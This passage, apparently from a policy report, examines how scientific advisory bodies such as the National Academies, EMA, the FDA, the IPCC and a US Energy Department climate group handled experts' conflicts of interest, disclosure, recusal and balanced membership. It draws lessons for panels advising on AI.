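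Three years later, the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and the news site MedPage Today investigated the committee and described the ties of the nine members whom POGO later cited. Some had consulted for makers of painkillers or been paid for educational programmes that drug companies funded. Others had been officers or board members of groups that took the companies' money. One member, Dennis Turk, had co-founded a group that collected up to $35,000 each from drug companies and arranged private meetings between their executives, FDA officials and academics. The committee's chair, Philip Pizzo, was dean of Stanford's medical school, and Pfizer had given Stanford $3 million for medical education ten months before the committee first met.

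Several members answered that they had followed the Institute's disclosure rules, and the reporters did not show that anyone had hidden a tie from the Institute. Under the 2003 policy, the Institute could know about all these ties without telling its readers. The reporters therefore mainly documented a failure to publish ties, which a more accurate disclosure form would not have fixed.

It is less clear whether the ties affected the estimate. Michael Von Korff, a co-author of the research behind the estimate, called it "a little misleading" because only 10 to 15 percent of adults have a substantial work disability from chronic pain. Pizzo defended it as the committee's best estimate. A committee could reach such a figure by defining chronic pain broadly, and the story does not establish that company money influenced this one. But people deciding how far to trust the figure had no way to take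 the ties into account.

A similar problem arose in 2019 with a new Academies panel on opioid prescribing. The Academies said the panel's 15 members had no conflicts of interest. The BMJ's *Investigation into National Academies reveals recent industry ties among scientists* found that seven of them had disclosed ties to the drug or healthcare industry in their recent papers on pain. The Academies' policy still covered only current interests, so its statement and the BMJ's finding could both be true. Academies staff could have found the ties in the same published papers.

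### Records that someone else keeps

Disclosure statements in scientific papers are useful for checking a declaration, but they are also self-reported. The BMJ also found that Victor Dzau, the president of the National Academy of Medicine, had not disclosed ties to several companies in some medical journal articles. JAMA corrected two of the articles. Dzau denied having a conflict and said the articles had complied with the journals' policies.

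The US Open Payments database is a stronger check because the information comes from whoever paid. Since 2013, federal law has required drug and device companies to record what they give doctors and teaching hospitals, including consulting fees, research funding, travel and meals. The government publishes the records online. Medical Xpress (2016) used federal records to show that a member of a pain research committee run by the National Institutes of Health had received more than $8,660 from makers of pain drugs. The institutes' director had told Wyden that all the members had made full disclosures. The members' forms were confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the member had declared the payments.

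NBC Bay Area's *Federal Advisory Panel for Pain Pills Rife With Links to Pharma Companies* reports that at least five of the 18 members at a recent meeting of the committee had ties to the drug industry. Open Payments doesn't include all such ties. The law behind the database doesn't cover payments to pharmacists, and Senate staff relied on a review of McPherson's work history. It also doesn't cover most donations to non-profit groups. One non-profit with a link to the pain research committee said that about 5 percent of its funding came from drug and device companies, but did not publish the amounts. Senators Wyden and Grassley later proposed extending the database to tax-exempt organisations, according to Pain News Network's *Senate Report Finds Opioid Makers Paid Millions to Non-Profits*.

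There appears to be no equivalent record for AI. An advisory panel can check researchers' job histories, patents and the funding statements in their papers. But no general public register lists AI companies' consulting fees, grants of computing time or gifts to university laboratories, and shares in private companies are often hard to trace. An AI panel that copied EMA's checks would mostly be comparing experts' own statements in different documents.

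### What disclosure does to advice

The best-known experiment on disclosing interests suggests that disclosure can make matters worse, although the usual argument for it is that readers can then treat the advice with suitable caution. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to act as estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. The advisers could examine the jars more closely and suggested a value to the estimators.

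Estimators earned more the closer their guesses came to the true value. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was more accurate. In the other two groups, advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The estimators learned about the conflict in only one of these two groups.

| Average value | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
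|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser's suggestion** | About $16.50 | About $20 | About $24 |
| **Estimator's guess** | About $14 | About $17 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more cautious. Their guesses were about $6 below the suggestions they received, compared with about $3 when they did not know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses were still higher. The estimators earned less as a result, and the advisers earned more.

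Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the person they advise to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to give biased advice once that person has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, published in 2011, reports their later experiments, which found similar effects with estimates of house prices and evidence that people think biased advice is more acceptable after disclosure.

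Disclosure may also make people feel awkward about rejecting advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation or a refusal to help the adviser. The pressure fell when the information came from a third party or when people could decide in private. This is reassuring for advisory bodies, since officials usually read about members' interests in a report or on a website and don't have to turn down a member in person.

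Other studies found benefits from disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers the chance to avoid a conflict, and more did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that the effect of disclosure on advice depended on professional norms. Disclosure made advice less biased where the norm was to put the client first.

Expert readers don't necessarily adjust well either. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 US doctors summaries of invented drug trials with different sources of funding. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. In an experiment at a medical journal, John and colleagues (2019) randomly varied whether peer reviewers saw the authors' conflict disclosures. Seeing the disclosures made almost no difference to the reviewers' ratings.

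The coin experiment is a poor model of a scientific committee in some ways, because its advisers worked alone, with no colleagues to contradict them and no reputation to lose. But readers of a committee's report face an extra difficulty, because they don't know how much each member influenced it. Even if the Institute of Medicine had published the ties of all nine members of the pain committee, nobody could have worked out from them how far to adjust the figure of 100 million.

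### Publication, privacy and recruitment

POGO, the watchdog group, urged the Academies to disclose as much as possible and let the public judge. The experiments weaken this argument, since people who know about a conflict may still not know what to do about it. A better reason to publish declarations is that other people can check them. A former colleague or a journalist may notice a missing consultancy that staff would not find in a CV. Experts who know their declarations may be checked have a reason to fill in the form carefully, and perhaps to turn down a consultancy.

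The burden of disclosure falls mainly on the experts. A published declaration can reveal a family's finances, and readers may distrust good work because of an old grant. Unpaid experts may decide that serving isn't worth this burden. In 2011, an IPCC task group judged that the rules international organisations use for salaried staff were inappropriate for volunteer scientists and might discourage them from taking part. The European drug industry's federation also warned that strict interpretations of what counts as a conflict under EMA's rules could worsen a shortage of experts, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*.

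EMA's experience suggests that an advisory body can publish its experts' declarations and still recruit. It has published them since 2011 and still has more than 5,000 experts. When it tightened its rules in 2025, only four members of its committees and other groups had interests that the new rules made incompatible with membership, and all four gave them up to stay. However, many of EMA's experts come from national regulators, and nobody knows how many people declined to serve because of the rules. A panel that depends on a few university and company scientists could lose more members.

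A body can leave out the most private details and still get most of the benefit of publishing declarations. To check a declaration, outsiders need to know the organisation, the kind of tie and its dates. The body can keep relatives' names and exact amounts confidential, or publish the amounts as ranges, as WHO does. In a field where most experts have ties to industry, the organisation, kind of tie and dates are also more useful to readers than a general statement that a member has "industry ties", which would not distinguish someone who once gave a paid lecture from someone who owns shares in a frontier lab.

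## Exclusion, waivers, recusal and limited roles

An advisory body that finds an expert has a conflict of interest can exclude them, hear them only as a witness, require recusal from part of the work, or grant a waiver. Most bodies use several of these options, but they differ in which one is their default and in what they publish when they make an exception.

### Exclusion and its exceptions

The National Academies exclude people with conflicts of interest by default. The 1997 amendment, which the US Office of Research Integrity reprints in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, allows an exception if the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies promptly disclose it. The amendment sets no test for "unavoidable" and leaves that decision to the Academies.

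In practice, the Academies call a conflict unavoidable when they can't find anyone with comparable expertise and no conflict, as they did for two members of the 2016 biotechnology committee. The notices in their reports name the member, describe the interest and state that a search found no equivalent expert. Readers don't learn whom else the Academies considered, so they can't verify the search.

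When an author has a conflict of interest, the IPCC first tries to resolve it. The author can give up the interest or step back from the discussions and decisions it affects. If neither is possible, the IPCC may keep the author only in exceptional circumstances. The author's contribution must be unique, the IPCC must be able to manage the conflict without harm to the report, and it must disclose the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. The Conflict of Interest Committee rules on the conflicts of leadership candidates, and a candidate whose conflict it can't resolve is not eligible for election.

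### Taking part without a vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether substances cause cancer. If an expert has critical knowledge but also a disqualifying conflict of interest, IARC can include that person as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists share what they know with the group but may not draft text about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

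When an IARC working group assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. IARC thus treated a salary from an advocacy group as grounds for keeping someone out of the evaluation. Under the European Medicines Agency's classes of interest, it would not be.

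EMA has a stricter version of the role. When only a few people have the expertise it needs and their interests would normally bar them, EMA can invite one as an "expert witness" to give written or oral testimony. The witness attends only the part of the meeting where the drug's maker is present and may question them, and leaves before the experts begin their discussion. The witness therefore has one chance to influence the experts, in front of the company most likely to object, whereas an IARC specialist can influence a working group informally throughout its meeting.

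Most FDA advisory committees include an industry representative, who joins the discussion but doesn't vote. In April 2025 the FDA announced that its new commissioner, Martin Makary, had issued a directive limiting official membership for employees of any company the agency regulates. The directive applies only where the law allows.

According to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*, the directive was likely to have little practical effect because a 1997 statute requires most of the industry seats. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* reports a narrower reading, under which the statute protects only the seats on committees created since 1997. The FDA had 33 committees in April 2024, at least one of them dating from the 1960s, so on that reading it could remove some representatives. On either reading, the directive doesn't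 directly affect votes, because the industry representatives it covers never had one. It doesn't apply to university scientists who consult for drug companies, who do vote.

### EMA's table of interests and roles

EMA handles most conflicts by recusal. Staff look up the expert's interest in a table that gives the restriction for each role. The main rules for interests in drug companies are listed below. "Out" means the expert takes no part in discussion, final deliberation or voting. The rapporteur is the member who leads the assessment of a drug.

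| Interest | Committee chair | Rapporteur | Committee member | Member of an advisory group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current job, general consultancy or shares** | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| **Current consultancy on one product** | Barred | Barred | Barred | Out for that product and others for the same condition |
| **Current investigator on a company's trial** | Barred | Cannot lead on that product or others for the same condition | Out for that product and others for the same condition | Out for that product and others for the same condition |
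| **Current company grant to the expert's institution** | Replaced for that company's products | Cannot lead on that company's products | No restriction | No restriction |
| **Close relative's current direct interest** | Replaced for that company's products | Cannot lead on that company's products | Out for that company's products | Out for that company's products |
| **Company job that ended within three years** | Barred | Cannot lead on that company's products | Out for that company's products | Out for that company's products |
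| **Shares already sold, or grant already ended** | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |

The restrictions are stricter for more powerful roles. A chair or rapporteur can influence a whole assessment, so an interest that would not stop an ordinary member from voting can disqualify someone from either role. The table's rules on grants are lenient, though. A university scientist with research funding from a company can discuss and vote on that company's drugs, unless the research falls under an agreement with the company to develop a product.

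EMA is much stricter about future jobs. Members must tell the agency as soon as they intend to work for a company, even before they sign a contract. From that day, EMA excludes them from all its activities, regardless of which drugs the new employer might have an interest in.

### Waivers at the FDA

The FDA relies more on waivers. A member with a financial conflict needs one because taking part without it can be a crime under federal law. To grant a waiver, the official responsible for the appointment must certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. GAO describes a separate check for circumstances that could make a member appear partial, after which the agency may authorise the member to take part.

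Under a law Congress passed that took effect in October 2007, the FDA could grant a waiver only to give a committee essential expertise, and it had to cut its rate of waivers by 5 percentage points a year for five years, from a 2007 baseline of 100. A second law removed these limits starting in October 2012. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* predicted that the change would make it easier to fill committee seats, whose vacancy rate had reached 24 percent that fiscal year. The FDA must still publish each waiver and the reasons for it before the meeting.

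Waivers appear to have become much rarer. GAO reviewed 83 committee meetings from 2004 and 2006 and found that about 16 percent of panel members had received at least one conflict-of-interest determination, according to The Gray Sheet's *Advisory panel conflicts*. In fiscal year 2021 the FDA granted 26 waivers, up from nine the year before, but these amounted to less than 4 percent of meeting participants. The comparison is rough because the two percentages measure different things and the FDA has since corrected its annual reports for 2016 to 2023.

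The FDA granted most of its 2021 waivers when experts were scarce or one member was in heavy demand. It granted 14 for three meetings on subjects with few available experts. One member of its vaccine committee needed a waiver for each of six meetings on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

In the same year, conflicts kept out 5 percent of the people the FDA contacted about serving. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2024) also testified that the agency has recused more members for conflicts than it has given waivers. The FDA announces waived conflicts at the start of a meeting but generally doesn't explain recusals. The public therefore learns little about the expertise the agency gives up to avoid conflicts.

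### D & A Pharma and the rival drug

A case about a drug for alcohol dependence led EMA to make its present table stricter than the previous one. The Paris company D & A Pharma applied for conditional approval of the drug, Hopveus, in June 2018. EMA's committee on human medicines gave a negative opinion in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination and wanted the committee to consult EMA's standing advisory group on psychiatry.

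The committee instead convened an ad hoc group of experts, stopped that group's work before it gave an opinion, and then convened a second ad hoc group. After another negative opinion, the European Commission refused approval in July 2020.

D & A Pharma objected to two members of the second group, known in the judgment as Experts A and B. Expert A was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen, and EMA said this work concerned particular products. Expert B was the principal investigator on a late-stage European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. EMA's policy at the time excluded an investigator only from the final deliberations and vote on the "relevant medicinal product".

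The EU's General Court dismissed the company's case in 2022. It reasoned that the group had reached its opinion collectively, that neither expert had led the group, and that the company had cited no statement by either expert that showed bias. It also found that the two drugs weren't rivals, since Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop drinking and AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less.

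The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reasoning in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). It applied the principle of objective impartiality, under which an EU body must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, however its experts behave. Any member of an expert group may have considerable influence on it, even if that member is not in charge and the group gives its opinion collectively. The company could not be expected to prove bias from the experts' statements, because the group's deliberations were confidential.

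The judges also found the General Court's view of competition too narrow. A patient might switch from one drug to the other as symptoms changed, so the question was whether doctors and patients could see the two drugs as alternatives.

Leaving before the vote was not a sufficient safeguard either. A company developing a rival drug could benefit considerably in commercial terms if Hopveus were refused. EMA therefore could not interpret its policy as allowing an investigator or consultant on a rival drug to join the expert group, even just for the discussions. The suspected bias here was against a new medicine, whereas most disputes about industry ties involve experts who may be too favourable.

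The Court accepted that EMA has broad discretion to balance impartiality against the public interest in the best possible scientific advice, and it did not forbid the agency to consider the supply of experts. But EMA could not use weak restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

The Court annulled the refusal on a different ground. EMA had promised in its published guidelines to consult the standing group for a drug's field whenever an applicant made a timely and reasoned request, and to use ad hoc groups only in fields without a standing group. The Commission argued that alcohol dependence required addiction specialists, and that three members of the psychiatry group had joined the ad hoc group anyway. The Court answered that the committee had never found that alcohol dependence fell mainly outside psychiatry. EMA chooses the 12 core members of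 a standing group for three-year terms, to reflect different schools of thought. The committee could have added addiction specialists to the psychiatry group.

In its press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), the Court states that a member of the expert group had a conflict of interest, but the judgment is more cautious. The judges corrected the legal test without deciding whether Hopveus and AD 04 were rival products, because they had already annulled the refusal on grounds relating to the psychiatry group.

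Because of the ruling, EMA annulled its neurology group's advice on lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and had to arrange a new meeting, Alzheimer Europe reported. The group had met three days before the judgment. Under the revised policy, according to a presentation by EMA (2025), a current interest in a product now leads to restrictions on other products for the same condition, and experts under a restriction miss the discussion as well as the vote.

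### Matt Clifford and ARIA

A drug agency can usually say which products a conflict affects. In 2026 a British government department tried to use recusal for a much less defined conflict. Matt Clifford, the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had decided to join the AI company Anthropic. ARIA is a public funder of high-risk science, not an advisory body, but the department had the same options for handling the conflict.

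In a letter to Parliament, the science minister, McDonald (2026), said that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed whether he could remain chair. According to McDonald, the department agreed in August to let him stay on the condition that he recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and that safeguards prevent the company from profiting from information he obtained at ARIA.

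Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. As managing director of international affairs, Clifford would deal with governments outside North America. ARIA was already an Anthropic customer with a commercial licence, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives had handled the commercial discussions behind an "ethical wall", and that Clifford had not taken part in them or known about them.

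Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal to resolve.

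On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor.

The department set stricter terms for those two months. Clifford now had to stay out of discussions as well as decisions, and the recusal extended to anything that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. Clifford could not use his position as chair to support the company's fundraising or public profile, and had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties. ARIA had to report to the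 department every fortnight on how it was applying these measures.

The new terms closed some gaps. Under the August terms, as McDonald describes them, Clifford could have joined a discussion and left before the decision, an arrangement the EU judges had found inadequate for an investigator on a rival drug. But a recusal has to be broad when the employer has interests across a whole field. A chair who avoids every discussion that might help Anthropic will miss much of the work of an agency that funds AI research. The word "disproportionate" narrows the recusal, but it also leaves Clifford free to take part in decisions that would benefit Anthropic and its competitors equally.

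McDonald expressed confidence in the stricter terms and asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures. He did not name any conflict that would be too large for recusal. EMA's rule on future employment would have ended Clifford's involvement on 31 July, which would have resolved Onwurah's question.

### Eliminate or manage

In his 2008 book *Doubt Is Their Product*, David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, argues against all such arrangements: "Conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The Irish Council for Civil Liberties quotes the line in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter urging the European Commission to keep experts with ties to AI companies off its AI panel.

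There are good reasons to consider excluding experts with conflicts instead of managing the conflicts. Managing a conflict means estimating how much a tie influences the expert and choosing a restriction to match. Since neither members nor outsiders can reliably observe that influence, a body may keep using restrictions that don't work. Exclusion avoids this problem and removes the temptation to choose a restriction because it is convenient.

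The usual objection is that a panel loses expertise when it excludes people with conflicts. An independent review that the FDA commissioned concluded that committees without conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible in some fields (Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*). When EMA proposed its stricter table, BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents European medical societies, warned that the changes could reduce the supply of highly qualified experts and ultimately the quality of EMA's advice.

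These warnings deserve some skepticism, because the FDA had an interest in a review that supported its waivers, and the medical societies' members stood to lose their places. The few EMA members with incompatible interests gave them up rather than leave. Two US vaccine committees also reduced their conflicts without a ban. An analysis in JAMA, which PharmaVoice describes, found that the rate of conflicts fell from nearly 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024 on the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and from 11 percent to zero on the FDA's. But vaccine research has many experts in universities and public health agencies. The 14 waivers for three FDA meetings in 2021 suggest that the shortage is real on narrower subjects, although the FDA itself decided that they were needed.

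Neither position fits the Hopveus case completely. The Court wanted an expert with a stake in a rival drug kept out of the whole re-examination of Hopveus, which is elimination for that drug. But the same expert could go on advising EMA about drugs for other conditions. The Court had also refused to treat every tie alike in a 2023 case about a cancer drug, when it held that the General Court had wrongly equated experts from a university hospital with employees of a drug company (IEU Monitoring, 2023). Excluding anyone with any link to industry would have gone much further than the judges thought impartiality required.

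EMA would probably have lost little by excluding Experts A and B. It could have consulted its standing psychiatry group, and called either expert as a witness if they knew something nobody else did.

The Clifford case is better evidence for Michaels's position. The conflict covered too much of ARIA's work for recusal to contain it, and the government could replace a chair more easily than a committee can replace the only specialist in a rare disease. Still, the case doesn't prove that managing conflicts fails, because the original arrangement lasted only days after it became public, which was too short a time to show whether it would have protected ARIA's decisions. It did fail to persuade Parliament, a serious fault in a safeguard meant partly to maintain public confidence.

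Recusal is most useful when a body makes many separate decisions and each member has a stake in only a few. EMA, for example, can move an expert from one drug to another. A panel that writes a single report on a whole industry can't reassign an expert to an unrelated decision, so its options are exclusion, a waiver or a role like IARC's invited specialist. That role keeps the expert's knowledge available without giving the expert a vote, but it depends on having enough members without conflicts to question the specialist and write the conclusions.

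## Balancing points of view

A committee can exclude everyone with a conflict of interest and still consist of people who agree with one another. US law therefore requires federal advisory committees to have a balanced membership, and the National Academies and the IPCC have their own balance rules. The rules differ in what they balance, which population they compare the committee with, and who judges the result.

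### What each rule balances

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in the functions it performs and the points of view it represents. Balance of functions means the members have the expertise for the task. Balance of viewpoints is harder to apply because the Act doesn't list which viewpoints count.

The separate wording for the National Academies, which the Office of Research Integrity reprints, gives them more freedom. They must use their best efforts to make a committee "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy" for its functions. This wording omits the phrase "points of view" and lets the Academies judge whether they have complied.

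Under the Academies' 2003 policy, a fully competent committee often needed members whose backgrounds might bias them, such as those with an industrial or environmental perspective. These members served as individuals, not as representatives. Conflicts of interest were still grounds for exclusion. Scientists with opposing views can test each other's arguments and may change their minds, but debate does not remove a financial interest such as share ownership.

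In their 2006 study of 21 Academy committees, Goozner and Maudlin checked whether this balancing took place. They classified 66 of the 320 members as pro-industry, based on their jobs, long-term financial relationships, writings, think-tank memberships or court testimony. Only nine worked for environmental or public interest groups or had close links with them. On about half the committees, nobody offset the members with identifiable biases. Goozner and Maudlin proposed limiting each committee to three pro-industry scientists, matched by at least as many members oriented towards public health.

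The significance of the seven-to-one ratio depends on what it is compared with. Equal numbers are the right standard only if the two camps are about equally common among qualified people, or if a committee should resemble a debate between them. If many more specialists work with industry than with advocacy groups, a committee chosen for expertise alone would also be lopsided. Goozner and Maudlin also counted long-term industry money as evidence of a pro-industry view, so some of the imbalance they found is in financial ties rather than in stated opinions.

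An advisory body has to know its members' views before it can balance them. Goozner and Maudlin report that when the GAO reviewed federal agencies in 2004, only the EPA collected and evaluated information about its advisers' biases. An Academies committee later recommended that the experts who advise on the US dietary guidelines fill in a form on biases and non-financial conflicts, which the standard federal ethics form leaves out. *Advancing Scientific Integrity Through Federal Advisory Committees* (Reed, 2017) reports that the committee also wanted an outside organisation with no political, economic or ideological identity to screen the nominations.

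The IPCC relies more on traits that outsiders can count. Its procedures call for chapter teams with a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and backgrounds, a mix of regions, gender balance, and both newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. Each team should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

A chapter's author list shows whether it has authors from developing countries, but it is much harder to check whether the chapter covers the range of scientific opinion. Authors from five continents may have trained in the same few departments. The rule on newcomers is the closest thing to a safeguard against shared opinions, since people who did not write the last report have less reason to defend it.

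| | Federal advisory committees | National Academies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the rule balances** | Points of view and expertise | Expertise and, under their own policy, perspectives | Views, disciplines, regions, gender and earlier participation |
| **Compared with whom** | People affected, interested or qualified | Whatever suits the study | Experts from all member countries |
| **Who judges** | The appointing agency, then possibly a court | The Academies | The elected scientists who lead each working group |

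### Whether courts can enforce balance

In the late 1980s the US Department of Agriculture had a committee to recommend microbiological standards for food. According to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*, its 18 members included six food company employees and six federal agency employees. The consumer organisation Public Citizen and five other groups sued because nobody on the committee represented consumers. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected their suit in 1989, but each of the three judges took a different view of the case.

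Judge Silberman, who later wrote the ruling on the Academies' laboratory animal committee, thought courts could not decide whether a committee was fairly balanced. He reasoned that the relevant points of view were "virtually infinite" and that choosing a fair balance among them was a political task. Judge Friedman thought courts could review the balance but had to leave most of the choice to the official who appointed the committee. He concluded that the committee in this case could be fairly balanced without a consumer advocate because its work was highly technical.

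In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, the third judge, Edwards, would have ruled for the consumer groups. Edwards relied on a 1972 House report that described an unbalanced committee drawing up a questionnaire on industrial waste. Its members were mostly from industry, and none were from conservation or consumer groups. Edwards argued that food contamination affects consumers at least as directly as industrial waste does, and that setting standards for it involves policy choices as well as technical ones.

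Edwards also proposed that courts measure balance by looking at members' employment and background, as Congress had done in its example, without questioning them about their opinions. The government said that two members, a Florida agriculture official and a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control, represented consumers. Edwards replied that both were government employees, and that Congress had wanted public interest members independent of both government and industry.

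Public Citizen therefore lost, although two of the three judges believed that courts could enforce the duty. Lower courts were unsure how to interpret this outcome. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS*, a 1992 case about an FDA committee, a district judge called the decisions so far a "legal quagmire".

Ten years after the food case, an appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi took up the question in a dispute about diesel exhaust. NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, was planning a seven-year study of miners' health and had its standing board of scientific advisers review the plan. Mine owners sued, seeking to have the board include highly qualified scientists employed, retained or at least recommended by the affected companies and labour groups.

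In *Cargill, Incorporated v. United States of America* (1999), Judge Smith wrote for the court that courts can enforce the balance requirement but should defer heavily to the agency. The court found that the board met the requirement without a representative of the mines, because reviewing a study plan was "politically neutral and technocratic". Anyone who challenges the balance of a committee's viewpoints must first offer some evidence that its members are biased in one direction, and the mine owners had shown only that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had not chosen their experts.

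The owners' second argument is closer to the problem facing AI panels. The Act also requires agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by whoever appoints the committee. Ten of the 15 board members at the first meeting on the plan were former employees or fellows of the health department, NIOSH's parent. Eight held more than $4 million in active grants from NIOSH and the National Cancer Institute, which were running the study together. Smith answered that NIOSH was the main sponsor of research in the field and that excluding everyone with a link to the department would remove many of those best qualified to advise it.

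The answer is reasonable for a technical review, but it makes the duty weakest in fields where one funder supports most of the experts. Two members were also negotiating for jobs at agencies whose powers might grow if the study found diesel exhaust dangerous. This troubled the court more, but the court still found no breach.

The mine owners won on only one point, that NIOSH had filed the board's charter with the wrong committee of the House of Representatives. Smith wrote that even then, a court should bar an agency from using an advisory committee's work only as a last resort.

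Courts also consider whether a committee has kept to its task. In a 1983 case that both Edwards and Smith discuss, judges accepted a committee made up almost entirely of corporate executives because its job was to apply business methods to government costs. The committee then moved on to food benefit policy, and a district court ruled that this made it unbalanced because no member represented the recipients.

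### The Climate Working Group

In March 2025 the US Department of Energy set up a Climate Working Group without announcing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose its five members: the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five question prevailing climate science and policy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) notes. That spring the White House also dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment.

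The department said the group's purpose was to "provide clarity and balance" on climate science. In April an Energy Department official told the members by email that their exact charge was to update the science relevant to the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding". The EPA had found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and US limits on emissions depend on that finding. Another email that month said the EPA would wait for the group's work and include it in its rulemaking. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes both messages.

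The group met in secret at least 18 times. Its report, published in July, said that warming caused by carbon dioxide "might be less damaging economically than commonly believed" and that aggressive policies to cut emissions could do more harm than good. The EPA cited the report 22 times in its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. More than 85 scientists and other experts answered with a 459-page critique calling the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy.

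On 12 August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the two agencies, their heads and the working group. They claimed breaches of the Act's requirements for open meetings and public records, and of its balance duty. They alleged that the department had chosen all five members for their skepticism and that none of them agreed with the scientific consensus (Environmental Defense Fund, 2025).

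The department's main defence was that the Act did not apply because of an exception for groups that meet to exchange facts or information with a federal official. Judge William Young rejected this argument on 17 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). In the same ruling, he denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, partly because they had already been able to comment on the report and could challenge any final regulation based on it.

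By then the department had disbanded the group. It argued that this made the remaining claims moot but did not contest the violations, according to *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*. In December Young ordered the government to produce the group's records, and in January he made it disclose 19 disputed emails in full.

On 30 January 2026, Young declared that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the violations were "now established as a matter of law". According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young also found that the government had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information by disclosing the records, and dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that it had broken the Act. The judge refused to stop the Energy Department from using the report or keeping it online. Environmental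 Defense Fund's *Records of Trump Administration’s Illegal “Climate Working Group” Available Online* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 pages of the group's records were online by March.

The plaintiffs won, but the ruling adds little to the law on balanced membership. The department did not defend its choice of members, so the court did not have to explain what a balanced group would have looked like. The remedy also dealt only with secrecy. Publishing the emails let people see how the five members had worked, but it did not change who wrote the report.

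No court ordered the EPA to stop using the report, but when the agency completed the repeal, it said in a footnote that it would not rely on the working group or its report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. It based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act instead. A 135-page report from the National Academies had meanwhile concluded that the evidence of harm was stronger than in 2009.

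The case exposes a weakness in Edwards's test. The food committee's members were easy to classify by employer, but the working group's members had backgrounds much like those of other academic experts, and only their published opinions showed that they agreed. A court that looked only at employment and background might have found nothing wrong, but the evidence of one-sided views that Smith required would have been easy to supply.

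The department's stated purpose also raises the question of what a committee should be balanced against. The Act's balance requirement applies to the membership of each committee. Under the department's approach, if nearly all official climate reports support the consensus, a government could say that five skeptics balance the existing advice, even though they don't balance one another. Any official could then appoint a one-sided group by describing it as a correction to an earlier one.

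### When expertise comes with an opinion

Sometimes an advisory body can't easily separate the knowledge it needs from the opinions it wants to balance. The National Academies committee on the future use of primates in research had to examine whether studies funded by the National Institutes of Health still needed these animals. Three of its four specific questions were about alternatives, such as cell cultures and computer models.

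By the Animal Welfare Institute's count, ten of the 13 provisional members had used animals in research, many of them primates. Three had expertise in alternatives to animal research, and two of those three also used animals.

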